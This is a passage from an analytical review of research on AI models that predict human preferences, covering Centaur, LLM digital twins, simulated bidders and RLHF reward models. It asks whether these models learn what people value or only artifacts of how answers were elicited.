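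Prospect theory's success across pools is evidence that it captures something general about how people value lotteries, but that could be an elicitation artifact that occurs in every pool rather than people's preferences. Suppose people value each lottery at its average payout, but the sum they state is 20% of the way from that value to the midpoint between the two prizes. A 5% chance of $20, and otherwise nothing, is worth $1 to them, but they state $2.80. A 95% chance is worth $19, but they state $17.20. Prospect theory fits both answers if a 5% chance is weighted as 14% and a 95% chance as 86%. It would then predict the stated sums accurately in every pool, but it would also wrongly predict that these people would choose the 5% chance over a sure $2. The test by Andrews and colleagues could not reveal this mistake, because it compared the models only on certainty equivalents.

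### Centaur and its critics

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, applies the same approach to many tasks besides gambles. Its training dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including tests of memory, learning and decision-making. The team wrote out each person's session as text and used it to fine-tune (further train) Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than models psychologists had designed for the individual experiments.

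In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could learn to predict such results as easily as real ones if they were in its training data. Orr and colleagues also point out that nobody gave the text versions of the experiments to people. Where a participant reacted to a shape on a screen, Centaur reads a sentence about the shape, so the two do not go through the same procedure.

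Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They tested other language models on one standard learning experiment. These models had not been trained on the experiment and were given only retrieved information about its structure, yet they fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur. If systems with quite different training reach similar scores, we can infer little from the score about how any of them works internally.

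A third criticism is that Centaur's accuracy can be misleading because the model is given all of a person's earlier choices before each prediction. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* with a task in which one of two slot machines pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. A rule that "people repeat their last choice" predicts most rounds correctly, because people rarely switch. But when the rule has to play the game itself, it tends to stay with the machine that now pays out only 20% of the time.

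Namazova and colleagues found something similar in Centaur. It predicted the next choice in this task better than the original Llama model did, although the choices came from a simulated learner, not from people. When Centaur played alone, with only its own earlier choices as history, it adapted weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama adapted more like the simulated learner. In a second task, which used human data, Centaur predicted choices about as well as a specialised model. But when it played alone, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more rounds left.

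An AI agent that shops for someone could have the same problem. After some months, most of the purchases it bases its choices on will be its own, just as Centaur based its choices on its own earlier ones when it played alone.

### Which parts of the prompt the models use

Xie and Zhu (2025) and Liu and Ding (2025) each examined four experiments and reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy without the task instructions or with only the record of past choices. If this result held generally, Centaur would be continuing a sequence of key presses and making little use of information about what people were choosing between.

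Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the charge more widely. They fine-tuned 14 language models on Psych-101, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. They also separated the text that a model reads into four channels:

- the instructions for the task
- the stimuli, meaning what the person saw on each trial, including the current one
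- the feedback after each choice
- the person's past choices

This made it possible to distinguish two versions of the charge. *History sufficiency* is the claim that past choices contain everything needed to predict the next one, so a model could ignore the other three channels without losing accuracy. *Format sufficiency* is the claim that a model also needs the surrounding sentences, but only as a template that shows where each choice comes in the sequence, not for their meaning.

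To test both claims, Oh and Gobet removed information in three steps. First they deleted the instructions. Then they kept the layout of every trial but replaced its content with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points", leaving only a minimal statement of the available responses. Finally they removed the layout too, which left little more than the past choices.

A model's score for each choice is −ln(*p*) nats, where *p* is the probability it gave to the option the person chose, so lower is better. A prediction that is certain and correct scores zero, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. For each step, Oh and Gobet calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. If a model scores 0.50 on a two-option task with the full text and 0.53 without the instructions, its advantage falls from 0.19 to 0.16, so it keeps about 84%.

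| Text given to the model | Share of the advantage that survives |
|---|---|
| Full text | 100% |
| Instructions removed | 84% |
| Content replaced with placeholders | −12% |
| Past choices only | −26% |

These figures are averages over eight models and 27 experiments. Replacing the content accounts for 75.7% of the total loss, removing the instructions for 12.5% and removing the layout for 11.7%. The 75.7% is a share of the whole fall from 100% to −26%, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of the information that the models had learned. Replacing the content therefore removed nearly all of the models' advantage over guessing.

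The results count against both versions of the criticism, at least as general claims. The earlier finding about instructions held up, since removing them made predictions only slightly worse. Past choices were also enough in the two experiments from Xie and Zhu's paper that fit this analysis, but not on average.

The negative scores suggest some caution about the size of the loss. A model with no useful information could score zero by giving every option the same probability. A model scores below zero when it makes confident predictions that turn out wrong, and the odd wording of the altered text may have caused some of these errors. Training new models on the altered text would better measure how much past choices alone can predict.

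### Equal on familiar experiments, unequal on new ones

Oh and Gobet also compared their models on familiar and unfamiliar experiments. For new participants in the 160 experiments, the scores of eight closely matched models ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537 nats, so the best model typically gave about 60% probability to the choice a person made, and the worst about 58%. Centaur scored 0.524 when Oh and Gobet reproduced it, although it is at least five times larger than any of the eight.

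On 18 experiments outside the training data, the gap between the best and worst models grew to 0.244 nats. The typical probability was about 45% for the best model and 36% for the worst. Comparing the models only on familiar experiments would have given a developer almost no reason to prefer one to another.

Larger models did better on the new experiments, whereas flexible algorithms transferred poorly in the study by Andrews and colleagues. These results need not conflict, because a random forest starts with no knowledge, while a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text. The larger models were already ahead on the new experiments before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning slightly narrowed their lead. Fine-tuning on human choices helped less on the new experiments than on familiar ones. All 14 fine-tuned models beat the best original model on the familiar experiments,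 but only three did on the new ones.

### Learning a procedure from its content

Oh and Gobet's last test comes closest to separating a preference from the way researchers elicited it. They shuffled the order of past trials and checked whether the models' predictions changed. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, so the order should not matter, and shuffling barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. The predictions did depend on the order in the other experiment, where people chose between smaller payments soon and larger payments later. That experiment used a staircase procedure, in which each answer determines the next offer. Someone who turns down $550 next year in favour of $500 now might then be offered $600.

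Oh and Gobet count this as a success, because shuffling produces a series of offers the staircase could never generate. That is reasonable as a description of behaviour, but if a model had learned only how patient each person is, its predictions should not depend on the order in this experiment either. If someone has a fixed level of patience and makes independent errors, refusing $550 and accepting $600 reveals the same thing about them whichever came first. The models must have been using something else, which could be the rule that generates the offers, an influence of earlier offers on later answers, or a gradual change in how people respond. The first two belong to the elicitation procedure.

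The masking test cannot separate preferences from procedures either, because the procedure is part of what the participant saw. Suppose the training data included the experiment in which students bid more for a mug when a high price was likely. Replacing the announced prices with "some prices" would make a model much less accurate if it had learned their effect on bids. Replacing the mug with "an item" would make a model less accurate if it had learned how much students like mugs. Both drops in accuracy would count as evidence that the model uses what the participant saw, although only the second model has learned anything about the value of a mug.

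Oh and Gobet propose using their models to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest accuracy that any theory of an experiment could reach given how erratic people are. Researchers could then use the gap between a theory's accuracy and the ceiling to see what the theory fails to explain. For valuations, part of that gap would come from the elicitation procedure, so a theory that had everyone's values exactly right could still fall well short of the ceiling.

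To test whether a model has learned a value that holds across procedures, researchers need data from the same people under more than one procedure. They can't get this from Psych-101 or its successor, Psych-201, which is 3.5 times as large, because neither dataset lets them follow a participant from one experiment to another.

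## Language models that answer in place of people

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides data that Psych-101 lacks, from the same people taking part in many experiments. In four waves, 2,058 American adults answered more than 500 questions covering personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and 16 classic experiments on biases.

They then made a digital twin of each participant, meaning a language model that answers as that person. The main version needs no new training. The researchers give the model a prompt containing the questions a person has answered, the options and the person's answers. They then add a new question and ask the model to answer it as the person would.

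The researchers took the new questions from the bias experiments and a pricing study, which they had kept out of the prompt. Participants answered these questions again in the final wave, which showed how consistently people answer the same questions. A yes-or-no answer scores 100% if it matches the person's first answer and zero if it doesn't, while a numerical answer loses more points the further it is from the first.

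| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 59.17% |
| Digital twins (GPT-4.1 mini) | 71.72% |
| The same people, answering again | 81.72% |

The twins' accuracy was 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when retested. Guessing is already 59% accurate, so the twins closed only 56% of the gap between guessing and the human retest.

People also saw the same version of each experiment both times. Someone who saw a high anchor in the first round saw it again in the last, so any lasting effects of the procedure would make their answers look consistent. A twin may therefore have to reproduce these effects to score as well as the retest.

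### How much the twins know about individuals

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people, covering 164 outcomes. Twins given a person's full record scored 74.8%, twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, and a model given no information about the person scored 73.4%. Random answers scored 62.9%, so about 88% of the full-record twins' improvement over random answers required no information about the individual.

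A measure of accuracy can miss what the full record adds. In an example from the paper, two people with similar demographics rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. If both of their twins answer 3, each is off by one point. Answers of 3 and 5 would also be off by one point each, but they would put the two people in the right order. An agent deciding which of two people should get a mug would need twins that get the order right.

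Correlation across people measures this ability. It averaged 0.20 for twins with full records and about 0.15 for twins with only demographics. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of 164 outcomes. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the overall results.

### Which biases the twins reproduced

In the study by Toubia and colleagues, people showed ten of the expected differences between experimental groups, and the twins fully reproduced six. These included the effect of describing the same outcomes as gains or losses, and a higher selling price than buying price in a hypothetical problem from Richard Thaler.

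Other human patterns were nearly absent in the twins. About 45% of people refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but protected against a flu with a 10% risk, while only 4% of twins refused it. The twins always chose the best strategy in a guessing task, while only about 30% of people did.

Like people, the twins showed anchoring when they estimated the height of the tallest redwood, giving higher estimates after seeing a higher number. But an anchor had no effect on their estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations, because 98.8% of them gave the correct figure, 54.

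*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) repeated these tests with six other models. The models had similar accuracy, from 67.8% to 72.0%, but reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced the most effects but was not the most accurate. In three of the models, between 93% and 99.95% of twins gave the correct number of African countries.

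In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) measured anchoring separately for known facts and invented quantities. The anchoring index is 0 if answers ignore the anchor and 1 if they move as much as it does. For people it is about 0.49. GPT-oss-120B scored exactly 0 on known facts and about 0.9 to 1 on invented quantities, such as those of made-up commodities. Bose points out that using the anchor may be rational when it is the only information available.

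Models may also reproduce an effect because their training data describes it. Bose adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people often repeat a group's obviously wrong answer. In the textbook version of the task, gpt-oss-120B repeated the wrong answer 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never when it didn't. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that digital twins strongly favoured the default option in a classic experiment but not in a new one.

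In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), 1,648 people made decisions in a chat after either a simple or a mentally demanding conversation. The demanding conversation strengthened some biases, and the models' predictions reproduced both the biases and this change. Memory of famous experiments is a less convincing explanation for these results, though it could still have helped, because earlier research had already linked mental load to framing effects. The GPT-4 models matched people better than GPT-5 did.

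How researchers set up a test can matter as much as which model they choose. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this by combining nine models with different prompts, anchors, questions and rules for outliers, which gives 2,430 ways to run a single anchoring experiment.

### When changing a price changes everything else

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, identified a problem with asking a model what a customer would do at different prices. They gave GPT-4o mini the price of a grocery product and asked it to fill in missing details. At higher prices, the model also gave higher figures for the price the customer last paid, the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired.

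These guesses are reasonable for ordinary shopping, where an expensive drink is often sold in an expensive shop. But an experiment is supposed to change one price and keep everything else the same. In simulations with 40 products, the share of customers who bought the product rose with the price at first, then fell. Among 991 people who answered the same kind of question, demand fell steadily as the price rose.

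Gui and Toubia blame the ambiguity of the prompt. A question about buying a drink at $6 could describe a shop that happens to charge $6 or an experimenter who set the price at $6. Adding details can create a different problem. When the prompt fixed the price of a competitor to Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor, and never when it cost more.

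The paper's solution is to tell the model that the experimenter draws the price at random, and from what range. The November 2025 version reports the average gap between the predicted share of buyers and the human share.

| Model | Design not explained | Design explained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, as released | 53.2 points | 39.7 points |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on people's answers | 13.4 points | 11.3 points |

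Without the explanation, the released model did worse than always predicting that half of customers will buy, which can never be wrong by more than 50 percentage points. The new prompt also told the model to act as an expert in predicting customer behavior rather than as a customer, so some of the improvement may have come from that change.

Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) returned to this task with four models, including GPT-5, in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*. Describing the experimental design was enough to align the models' answers with people's. In more complex games, where players have to work out what others know or will do, the models also needed guidance on how to reason.

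Like the coin toss in the travel mug experiment, the explanation removes a reason to treat the price as information about the product.

### Models as buyers, sellers and bidders

*Sparks of Rationality* asked language models for a buying price and a selling price for the same object, without having them play a particular person. The descriptions were otherwise identical. Before any attempt to induce an emotion, every model tested gave a lower price when selling than when buying, whereas people usually do the opposite. Other ways of framing the task did not change the overall result.

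The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful may make them favour fair prices over their own advantage. If so, the low selling prices reflect a habit acquired in training rather than how owners feel about their possessions. The twins did show the human gap in Thaler's problem, but this difference could be because they were told to answer as real people or because the problem was already well known.

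Auctions with induced values come close to testing models under the BDM rules. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) told five models what an item was worth to them and instructed them to maximise profit. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. People tend to bid more than that. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid less, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to bid more, and GPT-5 mini bid almost exactly the item's value.

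GPT-5 mini played best, but its bids would poorly predict human mistakes. They also give no evidence that it learned anyone's preferences, because the prompt supplied the value. The three large models without extended reasoning better indicated which auction formats people find difficult. Their bids were further from the best one in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions, as people's are.

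Studies that infer willingness to pay (WTP) from models' choices have produced estimates both above and below human WTP. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models make choices as travel assistants. Larger models' estimates were generally higher than human benchmarks, and changing the prompt shifted them. But *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a laptop study in which GPT-3.5's estimates for storage and memory were 64% to 90% of human WTP.

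*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT models often gave inaccurate estimates of willingness to pay. Some estimates had the wrong sign, so a feature people would pay for seemed to lower the product's value. Fine-tuning the models on people's choices in the same product category corrected the sign and brought the estimates roughly to the right size. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* that overall results similar to people's are not enough to justify replacing human respondents.

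### A human benchmark that researchers have corrected

The human figures in such comparisons are sometimes derived from people's answers. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared eight language models with ten decision models, a new kind of AI model that returns a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. One comparison used a field experiment by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais, in which applicants for call-centre work chose between a standard office job and an alternative, such as working from home, at various wages. The pay they would give up for the alternative is their WTP for it.

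The share of people choosing each job changed gradually with the wage gap. The leading decision models followed this curve, while the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. On average, the best decision model was $1.14 an hour from the human curve, and the best language model was $1.55 from it.

However, the human curve in this comparison leaves out the estimated effect of applicants' random choices. Mas and Pallais estimated that 25% to 30% of applicants were not paying attention and chose at random, and Saxena and colleagues corrected for this before fitting the curve. If 28% choose at random, half of them, or 14% of all applicants, pick each job regardless of pay, so the share choosing the flexible job can only vary between 14% and 86%. The correction rescales this range to 0% to 100%, so an observed share of 75% becomes (75 − 14)/72, or about 85%.

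The correction treats people as inattentive if they turn down the more flexible job even when it pays $5 an hour more. Most of them probably are, but some may strongly prefer working in an office. Saxena and colleagues applied the same correction to the models, nearly all of which showed little or no inattention. In this example, a model that matched the corrected human curve perfectly would therefore predict that 85% of applicants make the choice, although only 75% did.

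A smooth curve could arise either because each applicant switches jobs at a definite wage that differs from person to person, or because all applicants are unsure over the same range of wages. A model could match the curve without distinguishing between these cases, although only the first has clear individual preferences to learn.

### Why a bias is a poor test of preferences

A model can reproduce a human bias without understanding people, and it can lack the bias without having discovered what they really want. Suppose Cara values a mug at $4, Dan values it at $2, and the earlier formula with *a* = 0.6 describes their bids. The table shows what four imaginary models would forecast when prices range up to $10 and when they range up to $20.

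| What the model has learned | Cara's two bids | Dan's two bids | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average bid at each range | $3.80, $5.80 | $3.80, $5.80 | $0.60 |
| The mug's price in a shop | $4.99, $4.99 | $4.99, $4.99 | $1.00 |
| What the mug is worth to each person | $4.00, $4.00 | $2.00, $2.00 | $1.80 |
| Each person's value and the effect of the range | $4.40, $6.40 | $3.20, $5.20 | $0.00 |

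The first model reproduces the effect of the price range exactly, but its predictions don't reflect that Cara likes the mug more than Dan does. The second shows no effect of the range and also fails to capture this difference. The third has the largest error, even though it captures exactly what the mug is worth to each of them.

The twins that answered 54 resemble the second model, because they avoided anchoring by recalling a fact. A bottle of wine has no correct price to recall, so their answers give no reason to expect they would resist an anchor when pricing one.

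If a model reproduces a human bias in an unfamiliar experiment, that is evidence that it has learned how people respond to the procedure. An agent that spends someone's money may do better without the bias, but only if it also knows what the person values.

In the table, the models that have learned something about preferences give different forecasts for Cara and Dan. The correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found is therefore more relevant than the number of biases a twin reproduces. But even a high correlation could come from the procedure, for example if the same social security digits had raised all of a student's bids.

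## Reward models trained on human ratings

Developers use forecasts of human judgements to train other models. An artifact of how the ratings were elicited can then change how an AI system responds to everyone who uses it, whereas a bad forecast alone leaves people and products unchanged.

Developers now combine training on a reward model's scores with other ways of refining language models, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, they can reward correct answers directly. Human ratings matter most for style and other qualities that are hard to specify. A maths problem has an answer to check against, just as the card has a set value of $3, but a comforting reply is more like the mug, whose value depends on who is judging it.

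### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response gets a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

*P*(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If 75% of raters prefer A, the two scores differ by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. Equal scores mean an even split. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If raters rate single responses on a scale instead, the developer can fit the reward model to those ratings directly.

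The formula has no separate term for the procedure. Suppose that appearing on the left adds 1 to a response's log odds. If A is always on the left, raters choose it 89% of the time instead of 75%, and the score difference is 2.10 instead of 1.10. If the order is random, they choose A 71% of the time and the difference is 0.88, which understates the preference for A. Random order can't remove an effect that depends on the response itself, for instance if the interface makes long answers look thorough.

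The instructions given to raters can change what their ratings measure. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who answer as they think the developers would from raters who supply independent evidence. Developers can overrule the first group, but disagreement from the second gives them a reason to reconsider. A reward model trained on the first group's ratings predicts the raters' guesses about how the developers would answer, regardless of what the raters themselves prefer.

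### Ratings and rankings

An early study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate choices between pairs of responses. The two formats gave different results for about 60% of 500 pairs. In three quarters of these mismatches, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Only 14% of pairs had opposite winners in the two formats, as in the preference reversals between choices and prices.

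Raters also disagree when they all use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's choices with the majority choice of three others, gave half a point when only one of the two was a tie, and found 63% agreement. Ratings and rankings also agree 63% of the time under this scoring, so much of the mismatch between them may be ordinary disagreement between raters.

Their test results are better evidence that the format matters. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, both from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. People then judged the picks against a reference model's responses. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate over a random pick.

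| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two responses | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Rating each response | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

When the models are tested with ratings, the difference between the two kinds of training data is too small to favour either. A developer who tested only with choices would have concluded that rankings were much better.

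### Four kinds of rating

In more recent work, Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether one person's ratings in a single format agree with each other. They sort ratings into four kinds, shown here with examples in which the same person scored the same response out of 100 more than once.

| Kind of rating | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude, with no preference behind it | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | exclude it or give it less weight |
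| Constructed preference | a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | a reply that just repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, here not yet settled | an AI's agreement with a remark about insurrection scored 63 and 85 | use it for training |

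Their term "measurement artifact" is narrower than "elicitation artifact" because it mainly covers confusion and inattention. They usually treat wording effects as signs of a constructed preference.

The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated AI replies on a slider. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical replies. In nearly all the others, the person had rated different replies to the same prompt, and so had good reason to score them differently.

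The researchers then classified the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes, partly because they assumed that nobody could have a real preference about such replies. PRISM's slider showed no numbers, so some drift in the ratings is to be expected, but a shift from 10 to 100 is hard to explain this way.

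Their other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that meant the same thing. They found three such pairs, and a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help running a nuclear reactor dangerously and 0 to a reworded version.

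The first reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximising power output, which might sound more like an operator's goal. On average, people rated the second 15 points lower. The wording may have caused this, or raters may have inferred different intentions. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and changed average ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures probably overstate the effect.

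The 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points. An appendix describes verdicts from simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of only consistent raters flipped the verdict for 17 prompts, and panels of only inconsistent raters flipped it for 11. The headline figure may come from adding these, which gives 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, removing inconsistent raters flipped about 11% of verdicts.

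Li and colleagues also chose prompts to provoke disagreement, aiming for 64% to fall in the middle three of 11 levels of harm. Verdicts on such prompts change easily, and removing half of the raters at random would change some too.

The measure of inconsistency is a more serious problem. For each rater, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of the ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected from a random set of that person's ratings. Suppose two people's ratings each have an overall variance of 900, and both people rate the same five prompts on one theme, ordered from mild to severe. One gives 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, and the other gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Their ratios are 0.07 and 1.11, so the second person counts as far more inconsistent. Yet both put the prompts in the same order, and the second might give the same scores a week later.

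Strict raters also tend to look more consistent on this measure, because someone who rates most prompts in a theme near 100 has little room to vary. This could explain part of the strong correlation (−0.65) between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that unstable raters are more permissive, but it could also mean that the filter removes people who consider many borderline prompts acceptable.

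Some of those people probably hold real minority views. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, that more educated people gave lower ones, and that AI models predicted ratings better when adapted to individuals. But these traits and their interactions explained only about 7% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted inconsistency. Their filter would therefore not remove a recognisable demographic group, though it could still remove a minority opinion.

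They acknowledge as an open question whether filtering or reweighting raters this way produces a better reward model. Having people rate some prompts twice would at least show whose ratings are unstable. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 job.

### Changing the answers while the reward stays fixed

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, since revised), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues set the reward themselves, much as other experimenters set the value of a card. They taught people a delivery game in which players lose a point for each move, gain one for each coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal. People then compared pairs of short routes.

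To learn a reward from these comparisons, an algorithm has to assume what people are comparing. They might compare the points each route earns or the quality of its decisions. Suppose one route goes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1, while another goes three moves toward the goal, for a total of −3. The first earns more points, but the second has better decisions because it ends six moves closer to the goal.

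The researchers tried to push people toward one basis for comparison or the other. The table shows whether people's stated preferences moved significantly in the intended direction.

| Change to the procedure | People per group | Toward points earned | Toward good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number for each route | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
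| Teach it in one game, then ask about another | 10 | yes | no |
| Change only the question | 9 | yes | no |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted people's choices toward points, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to make people consider where each path ended shifted their choices significantly toward good decisions.

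These experiments had few participants, and the tests compared individual judgements, so ten people count as several hundred independent observations. The people who changed their answers when asked about decision-making weren't necessarily making a mistake, because that is a different question. The problem arises when the algorithm assumes they answered a question other than the one they were asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose designing the procedure to fit the algorithm's assumption, which usually led to a better learned reward. The learned reward was worse, however, when they taught people to add up points.

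The two bases for comparison hardly differ for a single chatbot reply, so the results don't apply directly to most human feedback on language models. They are more relevant to AI agents that carry out long tasks, where the benefit of a good decision may appear only many steps later.

### Raters who know they are training an AI

People may also answer differently depending on what they think their answers are for. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people responded to proposed splits of $10. Neither side got any money unless the person accepted the split. People who knew that their answers would train an AI refused more offers of $1 to $3. A second experiment found the same effect among people who would never encounter the AI they were training.

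Participants received 5% of their earnings from one of 24 rounds, so refusing $2 cost them less than half a cent on average. The training group saw a picture of a webcam in every round and the control group did not, so some of the effect may come from feeling watched.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same general result. The change persisted when people later played again knowing that their answers would not train an AI. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), people trained an AI that would respond to proposals, including their own. They could have taught it to accept unfair offers and profited later, but they still tended to refuse such offers, which the researchers take as a sign of intuition rather than calculation.

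Someone who turns down $2 in order to teach an AI fairness may be expressing a real preference about how AI should behave, which a developer might want a chatbot to learn. But an agent that negotiates for this person would be wrong to turn down $2 that they would normally accept. Raters usually know that their ratings will train an AI, so the data contain no comparison group that would show whether they would choose differently if they didn't know.

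*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters' working conditions could also affect their ratings. It proposes that people under prolonged strain, for instance from reading distressing material, come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. There is no direct evidence of this in the paper, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation. Chatbots may instead be warm simply because companies chose to make them so.

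The paper does show that hiring more raters would not remove such a bias. If strain affects 20% of judgements and makes a supportive reply 15 percentage points more likely to win, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, however many people take part. The paper proposes an audit to check whether replies about distress contain extra emotional support while replies to neutral questions do not. That pattern would fit the paper's hypothesis but would not identify the cause. Testing directly whether raters' preferences change with exposure requires companies' private records.

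### What happens when a model is trained on the scores

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 53% share gives the supportive reply a score advantage of about 0.12. That looks negligible, but the next stage of training can magnify it. Developers train the language model to earn high scores while penalising it for moving away from its starting behaviour. If *λ* is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result multiplies the odds of one response over another by

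exp(difference in score/*λ*)

If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, the 0.12 advantage raises the share of supportive replies to 77% with *λ* = 0.1 and to 92% with *λ* = 0.05, even though the raters were almost evenly split.

Training magnifies genuine preferences in the same way. With *λ* = 0.1, a 75% preference becomes a near certainty, so a bias of 0.12 in the other direction would make no practical difference. Small artifacts matter most where preferences are weak or missing, which Ghafouri and colleagues argue is especially likely for unfamiliar questions about values.

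Training can also lead the language model to produce responses unlike any that the raters saw. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite simulations by Gao and colleagues in which a model's score from the learned reward model kept rising after its score from a larger reward model, which stood in for the true reward, had begun to fall. If raters slightly favoured one sentence of reassurance, the language model may learn to write five. The developer could not tell from the original ratings that people would find this tiresome, because nobody had rated such a reply.

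## Tests that separate preferences from the procedure

If a preference predictor is tested on answers collected the same way as its training data, its score can't show whether it has learned what people value. Four other tests would reveal more. For each, the table gives the expected result for a model that has learned only how people answer and for one that has also learned what they value.

| Test | Has learned only how people answer | Has also learned what they value | Status for AI models |
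|---|---|---|---|
| Items of known value | predicts the inflated price, but can't infer the item's worth | predicts the inflated price and infers the worth | run with models as bidders; otherwise a proposal |
| A procedure absent from training | can't tell who will pay more | ranks people and items correctly | run with new people or new lotteries; a proposal for the same people and items |
| Random price ranges | inferred value moves with the range | forecast moves, inferred value doesn't | run for forecasts; a proposal for inferred values |
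| Later behaviour | can't tell who will keep the item | predicts who will keep it | a proposal |

### Items of known value

When offers ran up to $12, people selling a $3 card asked for $5.45 on average. A developer can ask a model to predict the sellers' asking price and to estimate what the card is worth to them. A model could correctly predict $5.45 but give the same figure for the card's worth, or correctly estimate the worth at $3 but wrongly predict that people will ask for $3. A good score on one question therefore doesn't show how well the model would do on the other. In their auction study, Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish between bidding as theory recommends and bidding as people do.

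The question about worth is too easy if the prompt includes the card's $3 redemption value, because the model can just repeat the number. In a harder version, the developer hides the card's value and gives the model the price range, the sellers' answers, and answers about other cards whose values the model knows. The developer should score the model on groups of sellers, because no model could recover $3 from the answer of a seller who guessed.

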